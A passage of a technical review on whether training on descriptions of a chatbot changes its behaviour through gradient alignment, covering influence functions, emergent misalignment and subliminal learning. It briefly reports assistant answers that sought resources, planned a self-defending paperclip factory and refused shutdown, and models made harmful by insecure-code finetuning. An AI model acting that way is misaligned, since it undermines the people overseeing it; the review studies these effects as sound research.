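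(η/4B) · (N − B)/(N − 1) · Γ

where Γ is the variance of the gradients of single texts. With 16,000 texts, an increase in batch size from 32 to 256 cuts the variance penalty to about an eighth, and with all the texts in one batch it is zero. This is why Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected implicit meta-learning to weaken as batches grew.

Smith and colleagues have good evidence that the penalty matters in practice, at least for one image classifier. They trained it at a learning rate of 2⁻⁹, well below the best value, and added the penalty to the loss explicitly. Test accuracy improved, and the best strength for the added penalty was 2⁻⁶, the same as the best learning rate without it. However, they measured accuracy and the size of the penalty, but not the alignment of gradients. Their derivation also assumes that the learning rate times the number of batches is small, which they call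 an extreme approximation.

### Does small-batch training favour alignment?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that the variance penalty favours alignment if the lengths of the gradients are fixed. But training can change the lengths, and there is a further problem with the penalty as a whole. For two batches, the squared length of the mean gradient is

¼(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² + 2⟨g₁, g₂⟩)

and the variance is

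¼(‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖² − 2⟨g₁, g₂⟩)

The modified loss adds the squared norm of the mean gradient and the variance of the gradients with equal weight, so the inner products between gradients cancel. For example, if the gradients are (3, 1) and (1, 3), the squared norm of the mean is 8 and the variance is 2. If the second gradient changes to (−1, 3), it becomes perpendicular to the first, and both quantities become 5. The total is 10 in both cases, because the combined penalty depends on the lengths of the gradients but not on the angle between them.

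Nichol and colleagues' result is consistent with this, because gradient flow on the whole dataset contains the same inner-product term, so the term is not specific to training in batches. At the same learning rate, small batches do favour alignment relative to large ones, because large batches keep the mean-gradient penalty but lose most of the variance penalty. That comparison is the relevant one for the batch-size experiment, but it is a weaker claim than saying that small-batch training moves towards weights at which gradients agree.

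Even less general alignment is possible by the end of training. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the training texts add up to zero, so they cannot mostly point the same way. The variance penalty can then only make them shorter. Particular pairs, such as definitions and their questions, could still be well aligned if other pairs were opposed.

### Why reliable definitions in particular?

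Neither derivation refers to reliability, so any difference between the tags has to come from the data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that aligning reliable definitions with their questions harms the training loss less than aligning unreliable ones. This suggestion can be made more specific by supposing that a step on a definition makes the model answer questions as if the definition were true. With the reliable tag, the step lowers the loss on the questions, so the inner product is positive and increases if definitions influence the model's answers more. With the unreliable tag, the step raises that loss, so the inner product is negative and rises towards zero if definitions influence the answers less. A general tendency towards higher inner products would then make the model learn more from definitions with the reliable tag.

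But ordinary learning could have the same result without any such tendency. Let a be the strength of the model's stored link between an alias and the person in its definition, and let b be how strongly the model's answers follow links stored under the definition's tag. The log-odds of the correct answer are then ab for the reliable tag and −ab for the unreliable one. Training on definitions makes a positive. Each training step on a question then raises b for the reliable tag and lowers it for the unreliable one, because this reduces the loss on the question. If b ends up at 0.8 for the reliable tag and 0.1 for the unreliable one, a new definition that raises a by 1 adds 0.8 nats to the log-odds of the correct answer under the reliable tag and 0.1 under the unreliable one.

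This explanation does not depend on small batches or large steps, but it does require the model to keep the two tags' links separate, and the linear probes did not detect the tag when the model answered questions. To choose between the explanations, researchers could lower the learning rate at a fixed batch size and train for longer, until the model has learned the first-stage answers equally well. Implicit meta-learning should then weaken in proportion to the learning rate if the variance penalty causes it, and stay about the same if ordinary learning does. Researchers could also follow Smith and colleagues and add the variance penalty explicitly while training in large batches.

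Both derivations also cover only batches the model has trained on, which do not include the new definitions in the second stage. Any alignment can extend to the new definitions only through what they share with the old ones, mainly their tag and format. MAML relies on the same kind of generalisation when it prepares a model for new tasks by training it on many similar ones. Generalisation is plausible here because the first stage had about a thousand aliases for each tag, and the higher cosines for new reliable-tag definitions suggest that it occurred, although the theory does not imply it.

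### The choice of optimiser

Smith and colleagues derived their penalty for plain gradient descent, but the language models in the two-tag study trained with Adafactor, a relative of Adam that needs less memory. If its rescaling of the gradient were a fixed diagonal matrix P, the second-order term for two steps would become

½η²P∇⟨g₁, Pg₂⟩

This raises the rescaled inner product, which determines how much a rescaled step on one batch helps with the other. So Nichol and colleagues' argument would still hold in a modified form, although the cosines in the study came from unrescaled gradients. In reality, P changes during training, which adds further terms.

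For Adam, those further terms may work in the opposite direction. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023), the terms that correspond to Smith and colleagues' penalty involve the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient, and they typically hinder the reduction of that sum. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, predict that the outcome depends on the batch size and on how long the optimiser's running averages last. A longer average of squared gradients can offset the hindrance when batches are small, but makes it worse when they are large. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) analyses Adam near a minimum with noisy labels and finds a preference related to the curvature of the loss along each weight, which is different from agreement between gradients.

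It is unclear how far these results apply to Adafactor. But the two-tag study trained its image network with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and the network clearly showed implicit meta-learning. Since Adam's bias differs from that of plain gradient descent, Smith and colleagues' penalty is at best an incomplete explanation.

### A model in which training links facts to their implications

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, describe another way training can connect texts, one that works even with infinitely small steps. They trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on facts such as "Raul lives in Paris" for everyone in an invented population, and on implications such as "Alice speaks French" for only some of them. They then tested whether it could supply the missing implications.

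In this model, a matrix contains a score for each combination of name and possible answer. The non-factorised version of the model trains the entries of this matrix directly. The factorised version trains two matrices whose product is the score matrix, as real transformers do. Both versions can represent the same scores. The researchers trained them on 80 names and 20 pairs, each consisting of a fact and its implication. Each pair applied to four names, and the training data included the implication for only one name in four. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the factorised one predicted the missing implications.

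The explanation lies in which of the many possible solutions gradient descent prefers. Huang and colleagues show that long training leads the non-factorised version towards the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The factorised version tends towards a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values and is low when a few patterns account for all the rows. A simplified case has two names and two answers:

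| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

Training fixes three of the entries and leaves x free. The Frobenius norm, √(3 + x²), is smallest at x = 0, so a model trained by minimising it learns nothing about Raul's language. The nuclear norm falls from √5 (about 2.24) at x = 0 to its minimum of 2 at x = 1, where the two rows are identical. The factorised version therefore sets x to 1, the same score that Alice has.

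The paper does not describe this as gradient alignment, but one can restate it that way. In the factorised version, the score for answer a and name s is the inner product of two trained vectors, o_a and v_s. The gradient of Raul's score for Paris with respect to v_Raul is o_Paris, and the gradient of his score for French is o_French. Since the two scores share no other weights, the inner product of their gradients is

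⟨o_Paris, o_French⟩

Training on Alice moves both o_Paris and o_French towards v_Alice, which makes them more alike. A later step on "Raul lives in Paris" then also raises Raul's score for French. In the non-factorised version, Raul's scores for Paris and French are separate entries with no shared weights, so their gradients are always perpendicular. A step on Raul's city can still lower the scores of all the languages, but it lowers them equally.

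This is the clearest demonstration that ordinary training can align the gradients of a fact and its implication, and it is a small example of the direct-update account. The model has only one layer, so it can't look up Raul's city and then use it to compute the language. Instead, the training update on the city also changes the score for the language.

The proof has limits. For the factorised version, it assumes that the model always pays equal attention to the name and the relation ("lives in" or "speaks"), and it guarantees only that training approaches a point that meets the necessary conditions for the smallest nuclear norm. If the model reaches that minimum, a correct implication beats every alternative by at least

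min{√(m_train/m_test), 1}

where m_train is the number of names per pair with a training implication and m_test the number without. For one name in four, this is √(1/3), or about 0.58. The non-factorised version has a margin of zero over the other languages. For that version, Huang and colleagues also prove failure when the model learns where to attend, provided that its weights start out uniform.

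The bound is positive with even one training implication, whether or not the link makes sense. If Alice lives in Paris and codes in Java, the model should conclude that Raul, who also lives in Paris, codes in Java. Huang and colleagues tested this by finetuning five large models on real city and language pairs, on the same pairs shuffled, and on three kinds of invented link. They gave the implication for 20% of the names. The table shows the mean rank of the right implication among ten candidates, where 0 is best.

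| Model | City and language | City and language, shuffled | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

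Five of the ten candidates are facts and five are implications, so a model that had learned only to name some language would average 2. This is a stricter baseline than random guessing, which would average 4.5. Of the 20 results for false links, 17 are better than 2, and several are close to perfect. The models therefore learn arbitrary links, though less reliably than true ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, which already favours the true links.

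For descriptions of behaviour, the important condition is that some examples show the fact and the implication together. Berglund and colleagues' auxiliary chatbots met this condition because they had both descriptions and demonstrations. When Berglund and colleagues finetuned on descriptions alone, there were no such examples in the finetuning data, so the bound falls to zero. The link would have had to come from pretraining, for instance from stories that introduce a character as German and then quote them speaking German.

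### Training a model so that one step works like a prompt

Researchers can also align gradients on purpose. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* adapts MAML so that one gradient step on a text has the same effect as putting the text in the prompt. For a text c and a question q, the method minimises the difference between two sets of predictions:

D( p_B(· | c, q) ‖ p_θ′(· | q) ), with θ′ = θ − η∇L(c; θ)

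Here p_B is the original model with the text in its prompt, p_θ′ is the trained model after one step on the text, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Another term in the loss preserves general language ability. Training differentiates through the step, so it adjusts the starting weights based on how the step changes the answers.

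The researchers applied this to Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model. The model answered questions about passages from SQuAD, a standard reading test, and continued passages from WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia articles. The percentages below come from a variant that uses the correct answers as targets instead of the prompted model's predictions, but the two variants performed almost equally well.

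| Condition | SQuAD | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no passage | 35.2 | 33.1 |
| Original model, one step on the passage | 47.3 | 29.1 |
| Meta-trained model, one step on the passage | 58.6 | 37.2 |
| Same, with the step confined to a meta-trained LoRA addition | 72.0 | 38.3 |
| Original model, passage in the prompt | 87.7 | 43.0 |

When the step updated all the weights, meta-training closed just over a quarter of the gap between finetuning and prompting on SQuAD, and more than half of it on WikiText. The content of the passage mattered, since a step on an unrelated passage left the meta-trained model at 29.7% on SQuAD. The method also improved performance on the reversal curse, though this was still harder than recognising a paraphrase.

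These results show that a model can have weights from which a single step on a text improves its answers to questions about that text. Such weights may be close to the pretrained ones. Meta-training restricted to a rank-one change, in which each weight matrix changes only by the product of one column and one row, reached 59.4% accuracy on SQuAD and 37.5% on WikiText, about the same as unrestricted meta-training.

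It is much less clear whether ordinary training finds such weights. The original model gained 12 points on SQuAD from one step on the passage, which suggests some existing alignment. But that model was not tested after steps on unrelated passages, so the gain could be a general benefit of taking a step. On WikiText, the step made the original model worse. Even deliberate alignment was fragile. The version meta-trained on single SQuAD passages scored 57.2% in a separate test with one passage, but only 39.6% after a step on 16 passages together, below the original model's 42.6%. Meta-training on steps with 16 passages raised this to 46.6%.

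The improvement also did not carry over between kinds of text. After meta-training on WikiText and ordinary finetuning on SQuAD, the model scored 47.8% on SQuAD questions following a gradient step on the passage, compared with 47.3% without meta-training. If alignment is this specific even when researchers train for it directly, alignment between definitions and questions about famous people is weak evidence of alignment between descriptions of a chatbot and its replies.

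## Measuring gradient similarity between descriptions and demonstrations

The direct-update account predicts that training on the sentence "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and training on an actual German reply from Pangolin change the weights in similar directions. It is unclear whether anyone has measured this for a described behaviour. The closest published measurement may be Krasheninnikov and colleagues' comparison of definitions with questions, which concerned facts about people. The computation is simple for a single pair of short texts, but the result depends heavily on the experimental setup and the baseline.

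### What to compute

A gradient step on the description moves the weights along −∇L, where L is the loss on the description. The experimenter can compare this direction with ∇s, where s is the log-odds of the German reply over an English reply with the same content. ∇s is a better target than the gradient of the loss on the German text, because much of that loss has nothing to do with the choice of language.

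The inner product depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the cosine does not, so the two measures can rank descriptions differently. Suppose ∇s has length 10. A description whose gradient has length 20 and a cosine of 0.01 with ∇s gives an inner product of 2, while one with length 5 and a cosine of 0.02 gives 1. The cosine is more useful for judging whether two texts rely on the same weights, and the inner product is more useful for predicting the effect of a training step.

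Averaging gradients over tokens instead of summing them changes the length of the result but not its direction, so the cosine stays the same. The choice of tokens matters more. In the description, mainly the prediction of "German" depends on knowing what Pangolin does. In the reply, the first word or two establish the language, and after that each German word makes the next one likely anyway. The user's question should be left out, because if the model also has to predict the name "Pangolin" there, the gradients may overlap just because both texts contain the name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues averaged over every token, including the alias, so part of the alignment they found may come from the shared name, although this should affect both of their tags about equally. To predict the effect of real training, however, the experimenter has to include every token of the description, because the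 training step does.

Averaging gradients over many texts before taking the cosine can greatly change the result. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a component of length 1, shared by all texts of its kind, and perpendicular noise of length 3, specific to that text. If the shared components of descriptions and demonstrations have a cosine of 0.1, single pairs of texts will have an average cosine of only 0.01. Averaging 64 gradients of each kind reduces the noise to a length of 3/8 and raises the cosine to about 0.09. A reported cosine is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many texts were averaged to get each gradient.

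The total inner product is a sum over layers, so predicting the total effect requires all the weights. Cosines for single layers can show where the gradients of two texts align, but studies have examined different layers. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, searched for finetuning examples that make models less safe. They used only the last four transformer blocks because this setting needed the least compute while still working well on a maths test. Ge, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTaskonomy*, studied a model that both produces images and answers questions about them. When they posed the same visual problem as an image task and as a question, the gradients aligned best in early layers, in the small sets of weights that rescale activations before attention. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on facts, the informative components were mostly in early and middle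 layers. If a description of Pangolin also acts in those layers, measuring only the last layers would miss its effect.

Storage is another reason to leave weights out. At two bytes per entry, one gradient of a seven-billion-weight model takes 14 gigabytes. Reddy and colleagues compress each layer's gradient to 1,024 numbers by random projection, and then to 64. Random projection preserves inner products on average, but with 1,024 numbers the error in a single layer's cosine is roughly 1/√1024, or 0.03. An error that size may not matter much for ranking a million training examples, but it would hide a cosine of 0.01, which could be enough to change Pangolin's behaviour over many steps.

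Training with Adam also doesn't follow the raw gradient. On Adam's first step, when its running averages contain only the current gradient, almost every weight moves by the same amount, so tiny gradient entries count as much as large ones. The most direct fix is to take a real finetuning step, save the resulting weight change Δθ, and compute ⟨∇s, Δθ⟩.

Finally, the experimenter has to choose a checkpoint (a saved state of the model) at which to compute the gradients. Gradients at the pretrained weights can help predict the effect of finetuning, but once the model has been finetuned, its gradients can only help explain the change.

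### Correcting for curvature

A plain inner product of gradients predicts the effect of one training step. Over a long run, training on other texts partly undoes that step, because the model also has to keep predicting them well. Influence functions, a technique from robust statistics, account for this by estimating how a model's output would change if one training example had slightly more weight and training then ran to completion.

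Let J be the loss on the whole training set, and let θ*(ε) be the weights that minimise J + εL, where L is again the loss on the description. At the minimum, the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ*) + ε∇L(θ*) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H (dθ*/dε) + ∇L = 0, and so dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹∇L

where H is the Hessian of J. By the chain rule, the influence of the description on the log-odds s is

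ds/dε = −∇sᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

This is the inner product from the first-order formula with H⁻¹ in the middle. H⁻¹ shrinks the step in directions where J curves steeply, since a small move there would worsen many other predictions, and enlarges it where J is nearly flat. This can reverse the sign of the result. Suppose a model has two weights, with −∇L = (1, −0.5) and ∇s = (1, 1). The plain inner product is 0.5. If J has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, the influence is 1/10 − 0.5/0.5 = −0.9.

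Real networks rarely reach a minimum, so H may have no inverse. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced H with G + λI, where G approximates H without negative curvature and λ is a positive number. The formula then estimates the weights the model would reach if it trained on the extra text while staying close to its current weights and predictions. With further approximations, they applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, though only to the feedforward blocks.

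For a short finetuning run on descriptions, the inner product with the optimiser's actual step is probably the better predictor, because the pretraining texts are no longer there to pull the weights back. Grosse and colleagues note that finetuning is harder to analyse with influence functions because its outcome depends heavily on the optimiser, which these functions do not model.

Tests of the accuracy of influence functions in finetuning have given mixed results. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) removed the texts that influence functions ranked highest from the finetuning data of a seven-billion-parameter model, then trained it again. The model's accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of texts at random or by plain gradient similarity. In *Do Influence Functions Work on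 Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They give three reasons: errors in approximating the curvature, uncertainty about whether finetuning has converged, and the possibility that the weights change without a corresponding change in behaviour. The last would also be a problem for plain inner products.

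### Descriptions among the most influential texts

Grosse and colleagues looked for the pretraining texts that most influenced particular answers from an AI assistant. In one answer, the assistant said its goal was to become superintelligent and acquire resources, and in another it planned a paperclip factory that would defend itself against attempts to stop production. For the largest model, the most influential texts for both answers were almost all articles about the dangers of powerful AI. One explains why a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its own off switch. Such an article describes how an AI might behave but contains no reply by an assistant, so by this measure descriptions push a model towards the behaviour they describe.

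For an answer in which the assistant refused to be shut down, the most influential texts were largely science fiction about lifelike AIs, which is closer to demonstration than to description. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such role-playing comes from both imitating examples and learning explicit descriptions, but they did not measure the two separately. They also computed the influences using pretrained models, although the assistant had been finetuned.

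They then wrote artificial training sentences to find out what raises the score. One test used the prompt "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was" and the answer "Zorald Pfaff". Reworded sentences stayed influential as long as the name came after the rest of the information. Removing the name reduced the influence to almost zero. Putting the name first also made the influence much lower, and deleting the rest of the sentence then made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. If descriptions of behaviour work the same way, "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" should align with a German reply better than "German is the language of the Pangolin chatbot" does.

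Ruis and colleagues examined knowledge of procedures in two models, one with seven billion weights and one with 35 billion. They estimated how much each of five million pretraining documents influenced each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. For the factual questions, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7% and 0%. The influential documents for reasoning often described or carried out the same procedure with different numbers. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included code or formulas for slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger.

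A document that influenced the model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others. This mostly did not happen with control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. However, Ruis and colleagues counted general descriptions of a procedure together with applications of it, so we can't tell whether a formula stated in words matters as much as a worked example.

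Several later studies examine emergent misalignment, in which finetuning on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They include *Follow the Gradient*, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) and *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). The standard experiment finetunes a model on demonstrations, but one finding is also relevant to descriptions. According to Reddy and colleagues, Vetter and colleagues (2026) traced features of a misaligned persona back to pretraining documents. An instruction-and-response structure, or phrasing typical of a model, appeared important for turning those features into misaligned behaviour, and an ordinary description of a chatbot has neither.

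### Confounds, and a control set for Pangolin

Two texts can have similar gradients for reasons unrelated to the described behaviour. Shared words are the most obvious reason. In a model with 810 million weights, Grosse and colleagues found that one of the most influential texts for the paperclip plan was just the word "paper" repeated. Shared format is harder to notice. Ruis and colleagues found that some of the correlation between their reasoning questions seemed to come from how the answers laid out their steps. Length can also matter, because averaging over a long text removes more noise from its gradient, which tends to raise the cosine similarity with any gradient that shares a general direction.

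What counts as a large cosine also depends on how many dimensions the gradients effectively occupy, which is hard to know. Chance cosines in D dimensions are around 1/√D. For seven billion dimensions that is about 0.00001, and almost any measured cosine is far larger. But gradients do not spread evenly over all possible directions. If they effectively occupy only 10,000 dimensions, chance alone produces cosines of around 0.01.

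Ge and colleagues make cosines comparable across blocks of weights by estimating the effective dimension d of the gradients in each block and multiplying the block's cosine by √d. A cosine of 0.05 in a block with an effective dimension of 100 then scores 0.5, while a cosine of 0.02 in a block with an effective dimension of 10,000 scores 2. The correction doesn't remove the effects of shared words or format.

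A better safeguard is to change one thing in the description at a time, much as Grosse and colleagues varied their sentences about Astrobia. The cosines below are invented for two imaginary models, and compare the step on each description with the gradient of the log-odds that Pangolin replies in German.

| Description | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The Pangolin chatbot answers in German | 0.060 | 0.015 |
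| The Heron chatbot answers in German | 0.059 | 0.004 |
| The Pangolin chatbot answers in French | 0.057 | 0.003 |
| The Pangolin chatbot never answers in German | 0.058 | −0.003 |
| Chatbot in Pangolin the answers German | 0.055 | 0.002 |

Model B gives better evidence for the direct-update account than Model A, even though Model A's raw cosine for the original description is four times as high. Only Model B's update is specific to what the sentence asserts about Pangolin: changing the name removes 0.011 of the original 0.015, and negation reverses the sign. In Model A, a sentence about Heron pushes Pangolin towards German almost as well as a sentence about Pangolin does, and shuffling the words preserves over 90% of the alignment. Model A's high cosine therefore reflects little more than shared vocabulary and a general tendency to write German.

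A control description that mentions French might make English replies less likely, which would raise the log-odds of German against English, so the experimenter should also measure German against French. The shuffled sentence should keep "Pangolin" ahead of "German", because the Astrobia results suggest that reversing them would lower the score by itself. Shuffled text is also harder to predict, so its gradient may be longer, which could make its inner product larger than the original's even when its cosine is lower. The value for the negated sentence has to be negative, not just smaller, to explain Meinke and Evans's results with denials.

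One name may simply produce higher cosines than another, whatever the text. To allow for this, the experimenter can also measure replies by Heron and compute

C = cos(P, P) − cos(H, P) − cos(P, H) + cos(H, H)

where the first letter stands for the chatbot in the description and the second for the chatbot that replies. Suppose that in Model B the last two cosines are 0.005 and 0.014. Then C = 0.015 − 0.004 − 0.005 + 0.014 = 0.020. Adding the same amount to every cosine that involves a Pangolin description, or to every cosine that involves a Heron reply, leaves C unchanged. The experimenter should repeat this with many pairs of names and judge the uncertainty by how much C varies among them, because hundreds of rewordings about one pair of names are not independent evidence.

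### A link that can appear only after training

Reddy and colleagues used a controlled comparison of this kind to study emergent misalignment. They took 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code from the original emergent misalignment experiment, in which training on the secure code had not made models misaligned. They collected harmful answers to non-coding questions from two models trained on the insecure code, a Qwen model and a Mistral model. They scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of the harmful answers.

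The table gives the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the two kinds of code. "Before" and "after" indicate whether the gradients came from the model before or after it was trained on insecure code.

| Model supplying the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion weights | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
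| Mistral, 24 billion weights | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the link between insecure code and harmful answers emerges only after the training that makes the model misaligned. The results for Mistral support this well. For Qwen the change is slight, and an original Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which had never trained on the insecure code, already reached 0.590. With 6,000 examples of each kind, sampling error in the code examples should be only about 0.005, so 0.552 probably reflects a weak link rather than none. The 0.247 in the last row indicates a link in the opposite direction, since secure code scored higher in three quarters of the pairs. Reddy and colleagues do not explain why.

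The finetuned models had trained on the insecure examples but not on the secure ones. Training on a text changes its gradient, so this difference could itself help separate the two groups. Testing insecure examples that the models had never seen would remove the problem. The measurement also covered only the last four blocks, so it could have missed a link elsewhere in the original models.

Still, the result for Mistral is a problem for anyone who wants to predict the effects of finetuning from the starting model. Kernel regression and the proposed test that predicts the effect of each description both use gradients at the pretrained weights. At that point, Mistral's gradients ranked secure code slightly ahead of insecure code as a source of harmful answers, which is the wrong way round. The first-order formula does not fail for a single small step, but the gradients themselves change during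 training, and a forecast from the start cannot allow for that. (The scores only rank the two kinds of code. Insecure code might have pushed the original model towards harmful answers too, just no more than secure code did.)

Gradients from a starting model have been informative in other cases. In the same paper, Reddy and colleagues used the small model Qwen 3 0.6B to find the examples in a large finetuning dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. They removed 20% of the dataset on this basis and trained three other models on the rest. The success rate of an automated jailbreaking attack fell from 47.7% to 37% for a Qwen model, from 38% to 30% for a Llama model and from 48% to 41% for an Olmo model. Removing the same share, chosen by a language model that judged the content, had little or no effect. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the path from insecure code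 to harmful advice is less direct, and so depends more on the particular model and its state.

Ge and colleagues also measured alignment before finetuning. They paired 19 image-producing tasks with seven abilities to answer questions about images, and used only the normalisation weights that had aligned best in their earlier experiment. They then trained on about 50,000 examples of each image-producing task, followed by 50,000 ordinary question-and-answer examples. Across the 133 pairs, initial alignment correlated with the later gain in accuracy (r = 0.53). This accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation, and the pairs are not independent because they share tasks. Still, the result shows that initial gradients can help predict the outcome of a long training run.

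Descriptions of a chatbot could resemble either case. The sentence about Pangolin shares a name with the reply it describes and mentions the language the reply is written in, so the two are more closely connected than insecure code and harmful advice. But they differ in format and are written in different languages, and the model may have to learn the link between them during finetuning.

An experimenter could find out by computing ⟨∇s, Δθ⟩ at each training step and comparing the running total with the measured rise in log-odds. If the first steps contribute nothing and later ones contribute most of the rise, training on the descriptions created the alignment, and no measurement on the pretrained model would have shown it.

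## Does gradient alignment cause the change? Evidence from subliminal learning

Measuring alignment between two gradients does not show that the alignment changes behaviour. The best causal evidence so far comes from training texts that are not descriptions. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of a teacher model by training on the teacher's outputs, even though those outputs are unrelated to the trait. In the best-known example (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025, *Subliminal Learning*), a model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers. A copy of that model, finetuned on the lists without the instruction, then names the owl as its favourite animal more often.

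The lists contain no sentence about owls, so the student has no statement about them to store and recall later. If it still comes to prefer owls, the weight updates have changed a tendency without such a statement, which is possible under the direct-update account.

Lists of numbers are a poor substitute for descriptions because they are samples of the teacher's own output, and the effect mostly depends on teacher and student sharing the same starting weights. A description changes behaviour through its meaning, whoever wrote it. For example, the rewordings in the chatbot experiments came from ChatGPT, a different model. Subliminal learning can therefore show that slight gradient alignment is enough to change behaviour, but not that the gradients from descriptions are aligned at all.

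### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about a single training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) describe the theorem as showing that a student that starts close enough to its teacher will acquire the teacher's trait, because the gradients for imitation and for the trait align at the shared starting weights.

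The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the teacher has also taken only one small step and the student minimises the squared difference between their outputs. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let L_trait be a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher's step is Δθ_T = −ε∇L_trait, where ε is small. Now take any input, however unrelated to the trait, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on that input with respect to its weights. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about JΔθ_T. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes one step towards the new outputs, with learning rate η, moves by

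Δθ_S = η JᵀJ Δθ_T

and therefore

⟨Δθ_S, Δθ_T⟩ = η ‖JΔθ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher. To first order, the student's step also lowers L_trait, unless the teacher's step left the outputs on that input unchanged. If the loss is cross-entropy on probabilities instead of squared error, an extra matrix appears between Jᵀ and J, but the inner product still cannot be negative.

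This result does not extend to training on descriptions. A sentence about Pangolin does not come from a model that has already been trained towards German replies, so training on the sentence could make those replies more or less likely. Any gradient alignment must come from what the model learned in pretraining about names, languages and chatbots.

The theorem also does not establish how large the effect is, and it covers only the first step. After that step, the student's parameters have changed, so its gradients are different and may no longer align.

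### Removing the alignment in a small network

Kitkana and Arora tested what happens over many steps, using another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments. The teacher and student are small networks with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that have no assigned meaning. The teacher trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, with a loss on the ten digit outputs only. The student started from the teacher's initial random weights and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55.3% of test digits correctly, although it had never trained on a digit and guessing would give 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

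At each of roughly 290 steps, the researchers compared the gradient of the student's training loss with the gradient of its loss on held-out digits. The inner product was positive on 78% of steps, but the mean cosine was only 0.0075. The network has about 270,000 weights, so random directions would typically have cosines of around 0.002. The alignment was small even for a small network, but it was usually positive, so its effects could add up over many steps. The loss on digits also fell fastest early in training, when alignment was highest.

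They then trained students with the aligned component removed, by subtracting the training gradient's component along the gradient for digits whenever the inner product was positive. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, no better than guessing, while the student learned to match the spare outputs as well as before. At a cosine of 0.0075, this component makes up less than 0.01% of the gradient's squared length, so removing it hardly affects the training task. This trained network behaves as expected from the two-weight example.

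This is strong evidence that the alignment causes the effect, but the intervention was biased. It removed the component on steps where the component helped with digits and kept it on steps where it hurt, which were about a fifth of steps in ordinary training. As a result, the student's loss on digits rose markedly, and harmful steps with nothing to offset them could account for part of the gap in accuracy. Removing the component regardless of its sign would show more clearly whether second-order effects contribute. The researchers also subtracted the component before Adam rescaled the gradient, so the actual steps may have kept some of it.

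Merely weakening the alignment had much less effect. Liminal training adds a penalty that keeps the student's outputs close to the untrained model's at first and then fades. Earlier researchers had found that this method suppressed subliminal learning in small language models. In the digit network, it reduced alignment during the first pass through the data, but the student caught up as the penalty faded and reached 49.0%.

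### Steering vectors in language models

In most of the language model experiments, the teacher is the same model as the student with a different system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. This teacher has taken no training step, so the one-step argument doesn't directly apply. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the model's activations with the prompt "You love cats" and with a neutral prompt. Adding this one vector to the activations reproduced much of the prompt's effect. Adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a bias, a weight the network adds regardless of the input. The algebra above therefore applies, with the vector in place of the teacher's training step.

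Their main student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they finetuned with LoRA on 10,000 number lists. The share of answers that named the cat as favourite animal rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. When they trained Qwen models of four other sizes on the same lists, the share changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Preferences also did not transfer through lists from Qwen to OLMo models or from OLMo to Qwen models.

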